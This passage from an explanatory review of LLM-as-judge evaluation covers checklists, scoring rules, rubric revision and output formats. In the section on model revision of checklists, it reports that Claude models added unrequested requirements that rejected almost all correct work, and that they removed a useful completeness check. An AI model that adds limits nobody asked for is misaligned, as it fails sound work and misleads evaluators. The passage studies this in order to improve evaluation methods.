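P(score ≥ *k*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β*ₖ*)))

θ is the quality of the text, β*ₖ* is the quality at which a score of *k* or more becomes as likely as not, and α is how sharply the judge discriminates around that point. (This α has nothing to do with Krippendorff's alpha.) Take two texts with qualities of 1 and −1 and a threshold of 0. If α is 2, the texts pass the threshold 88% and 12% of the time. If α is 0.5, they pass it 62% and 38% of the time, so a single verdict says much less about which text is better.

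Choi and colleagues gave seven judges four wordings of each instruction: the original and versions with typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms. They then calculated two measures. Prompt variation measures how much the spread of quality among texts with the same score changes between wordings. They consider values up to 0.10 acceptable. Marginal reliability is the share of the variation in estimated quality that reflects real differences between texts rather than measurement error, and it should be at least 0.70.

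On Topical-Chat, the researchers also tested more detailed instructions. These are the averages over five qualities for three of the judges:

| Judge | Prompt variation, original | Prompt variation, detailed | Reliability, original | Reliability, detailed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.64 |

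Detailed instructions made Gemini and GPT-4o about twice as steady but barely changed their reliability. Llama 4 Scout became no steadier and somewhat less reliable.

Changing the scale had the opposite effect. When judges rated naturalness, coherence and engagement on five points instead of three, reliability rose to between 0.90 and 0.95, but their ratings did not become consistently steadier. A seven-point scale brought no consistent further gain. Reliability was lowest, between 0.34 and 0.53, for a single yes-or-no question about whether a reply was understandable. If nearly all the replies were understandable, that question could hardly distinguish between them.

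These results make it more plausible that averaging is part of why checklists help. One yes-or-no answer contains little information about quality, but 25 answers to different questions can distinguish many levels. However, Choi and colleagues didn't test a checklist, and detailed instructions aren't the same thing.

### When checklists didn't help

*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) compared verdicts with human labels instead of with other judges. GPT-4o wrote a checklist for each task using one of six methods: a basic instruction, the same instruction with half as many questions, the same instruction with 1.5 times as many, an instruction to consider what a correct answer would contain, a round of self-criticism and revision, and a prompt from earlier research.

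Each of eight judges then assessed every item ten times. In the pairwise test they chose the better of two answers, and in the direct test they scored one answer from 1 to 5. The researchers suspected that checklists help mainly with difficult items, so they also tried using them only where a judge's ten verdicts without a checklist disagreed. They set a minimum number of dissenting votes for using the checklist, so a seven-to-three split qualified if the minimum was three or lower.

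This selective use significantly improved pairwise accuracy in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and method, and direct scoring in none. By chance alone, one would expect two or three significant results out of 48. The pairwise successes came from only half of the judges:

| Judge | Methods with a significant improvement |
|---|---:|
| GPT-4o | 6 of 6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5 of 6 |
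| Qwen2.5 32B | 3 of 6 |
| Four other judges | 0 of 24 |

Whether selective use helped seems to have depended more on the judge than on how GPT-4o had written the checklist. No method of writing it was best throughout. In the pairwise test, checklists written by considering what a correct answer would contain worked best for GPT-4o as the judge, while those written with the prompt from earlier research worked best for three of the smaller models. But six of the eight judges did worst with no checklist, so the pairwise results don't count against checklists in general.

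The direct test was less able to detect an improvement because it had only 250 answers, compared with 885 pairs, and its human labels were less consistent. The human scores correlated at only 0.35 on the easier tasks and 0.52 on the harder ones, whereas people agreed on more than 90% of the pairs.

Unlike CheckEval's judges, Furuhashi and colleagues' judges gave their own overall verdict after answering the checks. Without a fixed scoring rule, judges can weigh identical answers differently, as interviewers do.

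The checks were mostly reasonable. The researchers took checklists that had moved one small judge's scores away from the human labels and tested the effect of removing each check. About 40% of the checks were ones whose removal brought the scores closer to the labels, usually by a small amount. Yet when the researchers read the checks whose removal helped most, they considered over 85% of them usable. The human raters may have cared about something else, or the judge may have applied good checks badly.

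Selective use can reduce reproducibility because an item close to the threshold may receive a checklist in one evaluation but not in the next if the first ten verdicts happen to split differently. The evaluator can avoid this by recording which items received a checklist.

### Which checklists are easiest to repeat

*AutoChecklist* (Zhou and Tan, 2026) sorts checklist methods by whether they produce one list for each task or a shared list for all tasks. A model can write a list for one task directly or by comparing better and worse answers to the task. A shared list can start from reviewers' comments, qualities that experts have defined (as in CheckEval), or people and models thinking aloud while they grade.

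Zhou and Tan compared four of these five methods on 100 author replies to peer reviews. The correlation between the checklist score and the reviewer's rating ranged from 0.19 to 0.27. With only 100 replies, differences this small don't show that any method is better.

For someone who wants to repeat a verdict, it matters more whether the questions stay the same than who wrote them:

| Type of checklist | Advantage | Obstacle to repeating the verdict |
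|---|---|---|
| Experts write one list for all tasks | Anyone can reuse the same questions | General questions leave room for interpretation |
| A model writes a new list for each task in every evaluation | The questions fit the task | The questions can change each time |
| A model or expert writes a list for each task once, then publishes it | The questions fit the task and stay the same | New tasks need new questions |

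A checklist for all tasks can only contain general questions, such as whether the message is clear. Questions written for one task, such as whether the answer gives Mount Everest's height as 8,849 metres, leave much less to interpret. But if a model writes new questions for every evaluation, the verdict may change because of the questions rather than the judge. This effect can be large. Asgari and colleagues' model-generated checks failed nearly all the correct reports that their hand-written checks passed.

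The easiest verdicts to repeat therefore come from specific questions that someone has written once, tested and published. Malaquias Junior and colleagues did this with 12,920 checks that GPT-5.2 had written for their 1,000 conversations. They asked one judge to answer each check three times at a temperature of zero, and removed any check whose answer changed. They also removed other checks, including those that every chatbot passed or every chatbot failed, and published the remaining 8,408. Testing a new chatbot on these costs about $2. The researchers haven't yet compared the results with human verdicts, so the checks may not measure what users care about.

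Experts can screen the questions before an evaluator finalizes them, which is much less work than writing every question by hand. *Hunt Instead of Wait* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of AI agents that explore databases. A model extracted facts from hospital notes, company reports and survey answers, and more than fifty experts helped check that an agent could infer each fact from the data. This left a fixed list of 2,058 facts.

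Checks can also come from a ready-made bank. *CalibratedRubric* (2026) uses item response theory to choose the most informative ones, and this selection improved its results more consistently than any other step. To reproduce its verdicts, another evaluator would need to know both the contents of the bank and which checks *CalibratedRubric* selected.

For the storage report, one specific question would be about the old shared keys. A second evaluator could reproduce the verdict using the same report, saved questions, scoring rule and judge version. A report on another company would need its own questions, because that company would have different weaknesses.

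## How a checklist's content and scoring rule set its strictness

Saved questions make a verdict easier to repeat, even when the verdict is wrong. Suppose the storage company's checklist includes the question "Does the report recommend closing public access to the payroll folder?" Nobody asked for recommendations, so an accurate report may contain none. Every careful judge will then answer no, and if every check must pass, the report will fail every time.

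Asgari and colleagues compared the effect of such questions with that of changing the judge, using 72 reports on their 12 invented companies. Of the reports, 24 were correct and 48 had one planted flaw each: a missing finding, an invented one, a finding on the wrong account or an exaggerated impact. A person had written six checks per company, and Claude Opus wrote another twelve from the inventory alone. The table shows the share of correct reports that passed.

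| Form of judgement | Hand-written checks | Model-generated checks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Separate yes-or-no questions | 95.8% | 4.2% |
| All checks in one paragraph, one verdict | 97.9% | 4.2% |
| Each check scored from 1 to 5 | 95.8% | 8.3% |
| Separate questions, range over three judges | 95.8–100% | 0–4.2% |

Both checklists caught every flawed report, but the one with generated questions also rejected more than nine in ten correct reports. Changing the checklist moved that rejection rate by more than ninety points, compared with about four for changing the judge.

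The number of checks doesn't explain the gap between the hand-written and generated checklists. Going from two to four to six hand-written checks raised the share of flawed reports caught from 52% to 74% to 100%, while the share of correct reports passed stayed at 95.8%. With only the first four generated checks, 20.8% of the correct reports passed.

The generated checks failed correct reports because they required content that wasn't part of the task. For the storage company, the report had to recommend disabling public access, mention missing resource locks, and give a remedy for every finding. A security consultant might well include all of this, but Opus's instructions didn't specify what a report had to contain, so Opus used its own idea of a good report.

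Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, found a similar tendency in checklists for general requests. They classed 13.7% of model-written checks as strict but unnecessary, compared with 8.4% of checks written by human experts. In one example, a user asked for a program to convert every possible SQL database query for use with another database, MongoDB. The human checklist required the answer to admit that this is unrealistic. The model's checklist required particular software libraries, which led to rejecting an honest answer and accepting one that falsely claimed to cover every case.

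### Judges from other companies

All the judges in Asgari's experiment were Claude models, and a Claude model also wrote the generated checks. Models from one family may interpret a question similarly, which would make the choice of judge look less important than it is.

Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that a checklist's content matters a lot for other model families too. Seven models from several companies judged which answer was better in 1,147 difficult pairs. They were right 47% to 60% of the time with checklists they had written themselves and 73% to 85% of the time with human-written ones. Each model gained 22 to 28 percentage points.

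Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had judges from two families grade answers to 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. When the judges had the full grading standard, differences between answers accounted for 95.6% of the variance in scores and differences between judges for 0.2%. When Lin removed the detailed criteria but kept the official answer, the judges agreed as well as before (a reliability of 0.89, compared with 0.88). When Lin also removed the official answer, reliability fell to 0.63 and scores rose by 7% of full marks.

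A judge's own standard matters more when the written standard leaves more to interpretation. This fits the large differences in severity between Sunkavalli's essay judges, which had no official answer to compare the essays with. Claude models also differed in severity when Asgari and colleagues used general 1-to-5 scales and required top marks to pass. Haiku passed 12.5% of the correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%.

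Yes-or-no questions don't always close that gap. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models follow instructions such as keeping up the persona of a tour guide. Three judges, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, scored the same answers. Changing the judge moved a model's score by 5 to 9 points but hardly changed the models' ranking. In *ASSERT* (2026), which describes a method for auditing AI systems, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 applied the same criteria to 360 transcripts and mostly flagged different transcripts. When both flagged a transcript, they largely agreed on which criteria it violated. The two judges may have required different amounts of evidence to mark a criterion as violated.

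Some judges may hardly apply the written standard at all. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of a criterion while keeping the conversation and answer the same. The verdict should have reversed every time, but it did in only 16.8% of cases with Gemma and 32.2% with Llama. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been faulty despite a manual check. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of judges on university mathematics, reports that the average score GPT-5.2 Pro gave one model's proofs fell only from 0.93 to 0.91 under a standard that penalises advanced methods. This result is harder to interpret, because a small drop would be correct if few of the proofs used such methods.

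Asgari's result probably holds for capable judges answering specific questions, but judges on a panel drawn from several companies will likely differ by more than a few points.

### Generic checks on human-labelled answers

The security reports were synthetic and the researchers had decided what counted as correct, so they repeated the test on 160 AI-written answers and news summaries from RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked claims that the source text didn't support. Half of the responses were faithful to their source. Opus wrote ten checks general enough for any response and ranked them by importance, and Sonnet judged with the top three, the top six or all ten.

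| Instruction | Faithful responses passed | Unfaithful responses caught |
|---|---:|---:|
| Free-form verdict | 80.6% | 88.1% |
| 3 checks | 77.5% | 92.5% |
| 6 checks | 55.6% | 96.2% |
| 10 checks | 41.2% | 95.0% |

The first three checks were a reasonable trade, since they caught another 4% of the unfaithful responses and failed another 3% of the faithful ones. The other seven caught almost no more unfaithful responses but failed a further 36% of the faithful ones.

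One of the questions was why Oracle had two chief executives. A faithful answer explained that the founder, Larry Ellison, had stepped down and two people had replaced him. The judge failed it on a check against inferences that go beyond the source, because the passages reported both events without explicitly linking them as cause and effect. That check alone failed 21 or 22 of the 40 faithful answers to questions, depending on the run. Answering a question from several passages usually takes some light inference, and the human annotators had accepted such inferences.

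The effect was smaller on SummEdits, a dataset of conversation summaries. With ten checks, the judge passed 76.7% of consistent summaries, down from 91.1%, and caught 83.6% of inconsistent ones, up from 76.0%. The checks mostly prohibited things that a consistent summary doesn't do anyway.

When Sonnet read the ten RAGTruth checks as one paragraph and gave a single verdict, it passed 75.0% of the faithful responses instead of 41.2%. With a single verdict, one doubtful inference no longer had to fail the whole response. The paragraph format made no difference on the security reports, probably because a missing recommendation is harder to overlook than a debatable inference.

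### The arithmetic of scoring rules

If every check must pass, small error rates add up quickly. Suppose that a checklist has ten checks and that each wrongly fails 5% of sound work, independently of the others. The probability that sound work passes all ten is:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

No single check looks bad, yet the checklist fails 40% of sound work. If the rule allows one failed check, sound work also passes when exactly one of the ten goes wrong:

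0.95¹⁰ + 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.60 + 0.32 ≈ 0.91

The looser rule can miss real defects, depending on how many checks each one fails. Suppose a defect always fails exactly one check, and each of the other nine still gives a wrong result 5% of the time.

| Scoring rule | Sound work passed | Work with one such defect caught |
|---|---:|---:|
| Every check must pass | 60% | 100% |
| At most one failed check | 91% | 37% |
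| At most two failed checks | 99% | 7% |

Under the looser rules, the judge catches the defect only when it also makes a mistake about something else.

The 60% figure assumes that the ten checks err independently. If they all wrongly failed the same 5% of sound work, the other 95% would still pass. In Asgari's security task, multiplying the separate pass rates for each company predicted the overall rate to within 2 points, so independence was a good approximation there.

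The scoring rule also made a large difference. Opus had written another, shorter set of checks, and 5.6% of 36 correct reports passed when they had to meet every check. Allowing one failed check raised the pass rate to 69.4% with no change to the judge's answers. When the model instead reworded the checks over three rounds, the pass rate stayed at 5.6%.

The researchers don't report how many flawed reports the looser rule let through, but their detailed results for the storage company suggest that the number can be high when the checklist is concise. The hand-written checks caught all five reports with planted flaws, but four of the five failed only one check each, so allowing one failure would have passed those four. An evaluator whose checklist has unnecessary checks would therefore do better to remove them than to loosen the rule.

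Scoring rules matter less when a judge is choosing between two answers. Judges that compare answers with checklists usually give every check equal weight and average the results, according to *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026). *From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of weighting and grouping the same checks, and accuracy stayed within 1.7 points of the simplest method. An unnecessary check that both answers fail lowers both scores without changing their order, but in a pass-or-fail test it can cause both to fail.

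### Why accuracy can hide excessive strictness

A developer could miss a checklist that fails nearly everything by testing it on the wrong mix of work. People often build test sets for judges by planting defects, so most of the items are flawed. Accuracy on such a set is:

accuracy = share sound × sound work passed + share flawed × flawed work caught

Opus's shorter checklist passed 5.6% of correct reports and caught 98.6% of flawed ones. The hand-written checks passed 97.2% and caught 83.3%, since they missed the 12 unanticipated omissions. The accuracy of each depends on the test set:

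| Share of test items that are flawed | Hand-written checks | Generated checks | Failing everything |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 90% | 52% | 50% |
| 80% | 86% | 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 85% | 89% | 90% |

On a test set where 90% of the reports are flawed, the generated checks appear better than the hand-written ones, and a judge that marks every report as flawed scores even higher. Reporting accuracy separately for flawed and sound reports, or averaging the two with equal weight, avoids this problem.

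### Assigning credit and blame to single checks

An evaluator who knows that a checklist is too strict next needs to find the checks responsible. Counting how often each check fails an item isn't enough, because several checks may fail the same flawed report when one would have been enough to reject it.

Asgari and colleagues used the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation among the members of a group. Imagine adding the checks to an empty checklist in random order. A report's verdict changes from pass to fail when the first check that it fails arrives. Each of the failed checks is equally likely to come first, so each receives an equal share:

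share of a check = 1 / number of checks that the report failed

Checks that the report passed receive nothing. A share counts as credit if the report was flawed and as blame if it was correct. The paper illustrates this with four checks and five outputs:

| Output | Gold label | Failed checks | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Flawed | A | A: 1 credit |
| R2 | Flawed | A, B | A and B: ½ credit each |
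| R3 | Flawed | B, C, D | B, C and D: ⅓ credit each |
| R4 | Correct | D | D: 1 blame |
| R5 | Correct | none | none |

Check A has 1.5 credits, B has 0.83, and C and D have 0.33 each. D also has one unit of blame. The credits add up to three, one for each flawed output caught, and the single unit of blame is for the one correct output that was wrongly failed.

Whether to keep a check depends on more than its total. Deleting A would let R1 pass, because no other check catches it. B has more than half as much credit as A, but deleting it would change no verdict, because A also catches R2 and both C and D catch R3. D should be deleted, because that would let the correct output R4 pass without letting any incorrect output through.

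An evaluator has to recalculate the shares after each deletion. If B and C were both deleted, only D would catch R3, so deleting D would no longer be safe. A check with no credit may also catch a defect that the labelled examples don't contain.

The calculation needs only the judge's stored answers and one gold label per output. Furuhashi and colleagues' judges gave their own overall verdict, so testing the removal of a check meant running the judge again. The calculation assumes that a judge's answer to a question doesn't depend on the rest of the checklist. In Asgari's tests, moving a check to a shorter or longer list changed 2.1% to 3.5% of the answers, barely more than rerunning the same list did.

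### What models do when they revise a checklist

Asgari and colleagues had a model review checklists for gaps and ambiguous wording over four rounds, without showing it any gold labels. They started from two checklists: the hand-written one and the one that Opus had revised after seeing 36 labelled reports. The revised checklist included the open question about any other weakness. In some runs the model could make any change. In others it had to keep the number of checks the same, or could only delete and merge them.

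| Reviser | From hand-written checks: correct reports passed | From label-based checks: unanticipated omissions caught |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before revision | 97% | 100% |
| Opus, any change (two attempts) | 6% and 11% | 25% and 8% |
| Sonnet, any change | 64% | 25% |
| Haiku, any change | 6% | 67% |
| Opus, same number of checks | 72% | 17% |
| Opus, only deleting or merging | 100% | 100% |

There were only 12 unanticipated omissions, so each one is worth 8 points, but the largest drops are far too big to be chance.

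The hand-written checklist for the storage company became too strict as it grew. In the first round, Opus added requirements about remedies and minor settings. By the fourth, the checklist also required the report to mention missing logs on a second account, and three of its nine checks failed every correct report. The revised checklist also rejected the report that omits the old keys, but that report failed the same three checks, none of which concerned keys.

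The label-based checklist had the opposite problem, because all three models narrowed or removed its open question. Opus deleted what it called "the vague completeness check". Sonnet turned it into a closed list of the weaknesses it expected. For some companies, Haiku wrote the expected answer into the question. These changes were partly reasonable, because the models were given only the original inventories, which contained no extra weakness. For the storage company, Opus objected that the question's example hinted at nonexistent problems with keys, but the extended inventory, which Opus was not given, contained that problem.

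Across their revisions, the models deleted far more useful checks than harmful ones. Of the 186 checks they deleted, 78 had caught a flawed report that no other check caught, and only 2 had contributed to failing a correct report.

Human labels also changed how strict a checklist was. Seeing 48 labelled RAGTruth responses led Opus to add an exception to its checklist for slight errors in minor details. The revised checklist passed 71.4% of the faithful responses in a separate test set, up from 42.9%. One round of review without labels removed the exception, and the rate fell to 46.4%.

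Having Opus write its own tests didn't expose the problem either. Opus wrote 72 reports, each with an intended verdict, and the judge agreed with 71 or 72 of those verdicts in every round. The checklist still failed 94% of the genuine correct reports. Opus had included remedies in its examples of good reports, so its tests contained the same mistake as its checklist.

Other studies report mixed results from refinement. Zhang and colleagues found that repeated refinement changed Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 58.0% to 58.6% and then 58.2%, while GPT-4o mini's fell slightly. *RubricArmor* (2026) reports that adversarial refinement improves model-written checklists. In both of its examples, the checklist was too lenient because a missing or vague criterion let a wrong answer pass. Adding requirements is the right fix for such lists, but a test for excessive strictness would also need good answers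 that the added requirements might fail.

*CalibratedRubric* tries to select good checks without labels by keeping those that several judges usually answer the same way. Each check's score is (1 + cases where all judges agree) / (2 + all cases), so a check with agreement in 9 of 10 cases gets 10/12 ≈ 0.83. On one set with human labels, this filter raised the judges' agreement with people from 0.60 to 0.74. But the judges still answered yes more often than people did. A check that demands an unnecessary remedy could also pass the filter easily, since any judge can see whether the remedy is there.

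Qian and colleagues measured that risk by selecting revised checks that separated good answers from bad ones and gave stable results across judges. They found that 17.8% of the selected checks didn't fit the task. Removing unsuitable checks before the selection solved this and kept most of the benefit.

### Controlling changes to a checklist

Asgari and colleagues also tested rules for deciding which of a model's revisions to accept:

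- **A regression test** accepts a revised checklist only if it does about as well as the old one on labelled reports.
- **A freeze** protects every check that came from a person or from labelled examples. It also blocks new checks that fail more than half of a company's reports.
- **A credit-and-blame test** blocks the deletion of any check with a unique catch and the addition of any check that fails a correct report.

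The regression test used labels from four companies. For each rule, the table gives the worst result reported on the other eight companies after four rounds in which the model could add or rewrite checks.

| Rule | From hand-written checks: correct reports passed | From label-based checks: unanticipated omissions caught |
|---|---:|---:|
| Regression test | 70.8% | 100% |
| Freeze | 83.3% | 100% |
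| Credit and blame | 83.3% | 25% |
| Freeze with credit and blame | 91.7% | 100% |

The regression test failed once, when Sonnet's revision changed no verdicts at the four companies but many at the others. The freeze allowed new checks that failed only a minority of reports. The credit-and-blame test couldn't protect the open question because each company had only one report that needed it. To keep the test fair, the researchers ignored a report's own label when scoring that report, and without that label the question appeared to catch no flaws. They recommend having at least two labelled examples of each rare flaw.

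Combining the freeze with credit and blame worked best but still failed in one of ten series of revisions. Sonnet had reworded the open question so heavily that the program treated it as a new check, and the reworded question then failed correct reports. The combination also recovered only about half of the loss on SummEdits, where the labels had mainly led to new exceptions within existing checks. The program didn't recognise that it should freeze all of those checks.

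Restricting a model to deleting or merging checks is simpler and was safe on the security reports, but on SummEdits it reduced the share of consistent summaries that passed from 78% to 71%, because merging produced longer questions with more ways to fail.

Even an accepted revision to a rubric makes old and new verdicts hard to compare. Asgari and colleagues cite work by Ding and colleagues in which edits that passed the usual validation still shifted a judge's preferences by up to 27.9%. Evaluators therefore need to record which wording produced each result. In the open-source evaluation tool documented in Drupal's *Rubrics and deterministic checks*, any test question that uses a shared rubric must name the rubric and its version, such as "support_tone@1.0".

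### Revising a checklist from human-AI disagreement

Gold labels for whole reports show only that a checklist is wrong somewhere, but human answers to each check can show where. In *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues (2026) used such answers to revise GRoLTS, a list of 21 yes-or-no questions about how well a study reports its methods. GRoLTS applies to studies that group people by how something, such as their symptoms, develops over time. Experts had already used it to assess 38 studies of PTSD.

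The researchers compared answers from five AI judges with the experts' answers to find the questions on which they disagreed. One question asked whether a study reported the size of each group for all the statistical models it had tested. The AI judges often answered yes after finding the sizes for only some of the models, while the experts required all of them. The researchers split this question into one about the final model and another about all the models. They discussed their proposed changes with eight experts before finishing the new version.

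Agreement among the five judges and the human expert on the PTSD studies rose from a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 with the new checklist. It was also 0.60 on studies of school achievement and 0.61 on studies of youth delinquency. The judges never used the old checklist on those two sets, so these results show that the new one works on other topics, but not how much the revision helped there.

Clearer wording accounts for only part of the gain. The researchers also dropped four troublesome questions, including one on which the models had matched the experts only about 10% of the time. Removing such questions raises average agreement even if the remaining ones are no better understood. For the PTSD studies, the researchers matched the experts' old answers to the new questions instead of having experts assess the studies again with the new checklist. This matching may have introduced errors in either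 direction.

The revision also changed what the checklist measures. The question with 10% agreement was whether a study included a plot of the average trajectories for every model. The judges tended to answer yes after finding a single plot, and few studies included all of them. A study can now omit those plots without losing a point.

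## How the required form of the answer changes the verdict

Once the checks and the scoring rule are fixed, an evaluator still has to decide how the judge should reply. The judge can write ordinary text or fill in set fields, answer yes or no or give a score, and take the checks together or one at a time. It may also have to explain its verdict or propose a repair. These choices can change the verdict even though the standard for good work stays the same.

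### Enforced reply formats

A schema is a machine-readable description of the reply, for example an explanation followed by a verdict that must be "pass" or "fail". The usual way to enforce one is constrained decoding. Before the model picks each token, the program rules out every token that would break the format and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Suppose a judge has finished explaining its view of the storage report and would next write "pass" with probability 0.50, "fail" with probability 0.30 and something else with probability 0.20. With the third option ruled out, the probabilities become:

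pass: 0.50 / 0.80 = 0.625

fail: 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375

Every run now ends in a readable verdict. But if the judge samples at a temperature of 1, two runs still disagree with probability 2 × 0.625 × 0.375 ≈ 0.47, the same probability as for two readable runs before.

Ayyagari's program could not read 24% of Gemini's replies because the verdict came at the end, and many replies hit the limit of 4,096 tokens before reaching it. An explanation for this task normally takes a few hundred tokens. Ayyagari attributes the long ones to a known fault in which a model keeps repeating the same passage, probably triggered here by the very small reasoning allowance. Claude Haiku 4.5 had almost no unreadable replies under the same instructions.

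With a schema, at least 99.8% of verdicts were readable for every judge and benchmark. It isn't clear why the schema worked so well, since a model can also repeat itself inside the explanation field. Verdicts still changed with the schema on, and Gemini's flip rates were about 5%.

Unreadable replies matter most when software silently turns them into verdicts. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports that nine requests to one judge failed in the main run. The evaluation software recorded three of them as "criterion not met", so technical failures looked like defects in the work being judged.

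Researchers disagree about whether strict formats also make models reason worse. In 2024 Tam and colleagues found that models did worse on maths and word puzzles when they had to reason inside JSON, a common data format, than when they reasoned freely. dottxt, a company that makes software for forcing models' output into a set format, objected that the comparison was unfair.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, largely side with dottxt. They first show that, with the same instructions and the same reasoning, a constraint that permits the correct answer can't make that answer less likely:

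P(correct, constrained) = P(correct) / Z

At each token of the correct answer, the model gives some total probability to the permitted tokens. Z is the product of these totals and is never more than 1. In the storage example Z is 0.80, so the chance of the correct verdict, "fail", rises from 0.30 to 0.375, and the chance of the wrong verdict also rises, from 0.50 to 0.625. An unreadable reply counts as wrong in the proof, so the constraint helps less if the evaluator would otherwise rerun unreadable replies.

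The theorem doesn't cover formats that change the reasoning. In one experiment, six Qwen models joined the last letters of several names into a word. They reasoned freely, and a second model then extracted the answer from their reasoning. Constraining only this second step raised accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 percentage points. When the models had to put their reasoning into a JSON field instead, four of the six scored 13 to 21 points lower than with free reasoning and a constrained answer. Those four results also varied widely with the wording of the instructions, with standard deviations of 19 to 28 points. This fits Nguyen and colleagues' view that most of the reported losses come from differences in instructions and format rather than from ruling out tokens.

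Small models may be more vulnerable to errors caused by a rigid output format. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that a model with fewer than three billion parameters may need to write out intermediate steps, and that a rigid schema forces those steps into fields designed for software. The model can then give a wrong answer that still fits the schema.

None of these experiments involved judging, so the size of any effect on verdicts is unknown. A sensible precaution is to let the judge explain first and constrain only the verdict. Ayyagari's schema did roughly this by placing the explanation before the verdict.

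### Scores and yes-or-no answers

A judge has more opportunities to change its answer on a scale than on a yes-or-no question. Suppose a judge's impression of a report can fall anywhere from 0 to 5, and a rerun may change the answer if the impression lies within 0.25 of a boundary between two answers. A yes-or-no question has one boundary, so 0.5/5 = 10% of reports are at risk, compared with 40% for a five-point scale, which has four boundaries. Many of these changes will be harmless, because moving from 2 to 3 makes no difference if the pass mark is 4.

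In Rao and Callison-Burch's data, AI judges repeated their answers more often on sets with yes-or-no criteria, as expected. Three inexpensive judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) assessed 5,003 combinations of a piece of work and a criterion, drawn from nine sets with human labels, and the researchers reran about a tenth of the material. The judges gave the same answer in 93% to 96% of cases on the two sets with yes-or-no criteria, and in 84% to 91% on the other seven, which mostly use scales.

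The gap doesn't come only from the number of boundaries. For the scales, the researchers also calculated a version of kappa that treats a near miss as a small disagreement:

| Judge | Yes-or-no criteria, kappa | Scales, weighted kappa |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.89 | 0.71 |

Even by this more lenient measure, two judges were less consistent on scales than on yes-or-no verdicts, while Gemini was equally consistent on both. The yes-or-no sets contain chemistry answers and medical conversations, and the scale sets contain mostly essays and dialogue, so subject matter could explain some of the difference.

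Judges may also use a scale differently from people. On a set of essays by learners of English, 36.3% of the human ratings were in the top two of five levels, compared with at most 4.2% for any of the three judges. Sunkavalli tested whether judges are harsher on strong essays than on weak ones by grouping English essays by one trained rater's score and comparing the judges' scores with a second rater's. All eleven judges were harsher on strong essays in two of the four essay sets. The pattern was absent from the third set and reversed in the fourth. Where it occurs, adding the same number of points to every score can't correct it.

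How a program chooses a level from a model's output can matter as much as the number of levels on the scale. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of text. Suppose such a model gives levels 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35. The most probable level is 1, but the average is 0.40 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.35 × 3 = 1.95, which rounds to 2.

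The researchers asked models to rate either by choosing a level or by returning a rounded average, using the same level descriptions for both. When a model called Jev rated single conversation turns, it matched the human label 56.2% of the time by choosing a level and 66.7% by returning an average. With Perplexity's Decider, the average matched the human label more often on one set of dialogue replies (69.4% against 60.6%) but less often on assistant replies (55.3% against 63.1%). An evaluator would therefore have to test both methods on the specific task.

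There is much less direct evidence on how to word the levels. Choi and colleagues found that five points work better than three, but that finding concerns the number of levels, not their wording. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that their judges were harsh because the written criteria left out conventions that the human raters had learned. They suggest repeating the essay test with sample essays for each level, and with a grammar scale that names observable features instead of describing its top level as "native-like", but they haven't run either test.

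### All checks together or one at a time

An evaluator with ten checks can send them in one request or in ten. A single request costs less, but the answer to one check can influence the others. Psychologists call a form of this in human raters the halo effect, where one impression affects ratings that should be separate. A judge that rates the storage report as well written might then be more likely to call it complete.

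Halo is hard to measure because good qualities often occur together. A student who argues well may also have good grammar. Sunkavalli used a statistical model to predict each sub-score from the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the category's difficulty, then measured how strongly the remaining errors correlated across categories. In a first comparison, the correlations averaged 0.26 for AI judges and 0.15 for people, which suggested that the AI judges showed more halo, although the people had scored different essays, in another language and on other categories.

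When judges and people scored the same English essays on the same categories, the result reversed:

| Essay set | Median judge | Human rater 1 | Human rater 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.59 |

Sunkavalli treats the question as unresolved. The human figures were much lower, between 0.00 and 0.26, when calculated from the human raters alone, so the method strongly affects the answer.

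The effect of separate calls was clearer. When six inexpensive judges scored each of the five Brazilian essay categories in its own call, the median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. The sub-scores became more distinct, but not necessarily more accurate.

Halo pulls ratings towards each other, but checks can influence one another in other ways. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) uses the term "rubric interference" for any change in the answer to one check that depends on which other checks accompany it. The researchers looked for it by asking each check alone and then with the rest, comparing smaller sets of checks with larger ones, changing the order, and adding checks from unrelated conversations.

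In one example, a judge that rated only the factual support for an answer about business ethics gave it 3 out of 5, on the grounds that the idea was accurate but had no citation. When the judge rated three qualities together, it gave factual support a 2, and its stated reason was that the answer contained no factual evidence at all. Its rating for comprehension rose from 3 to 4.

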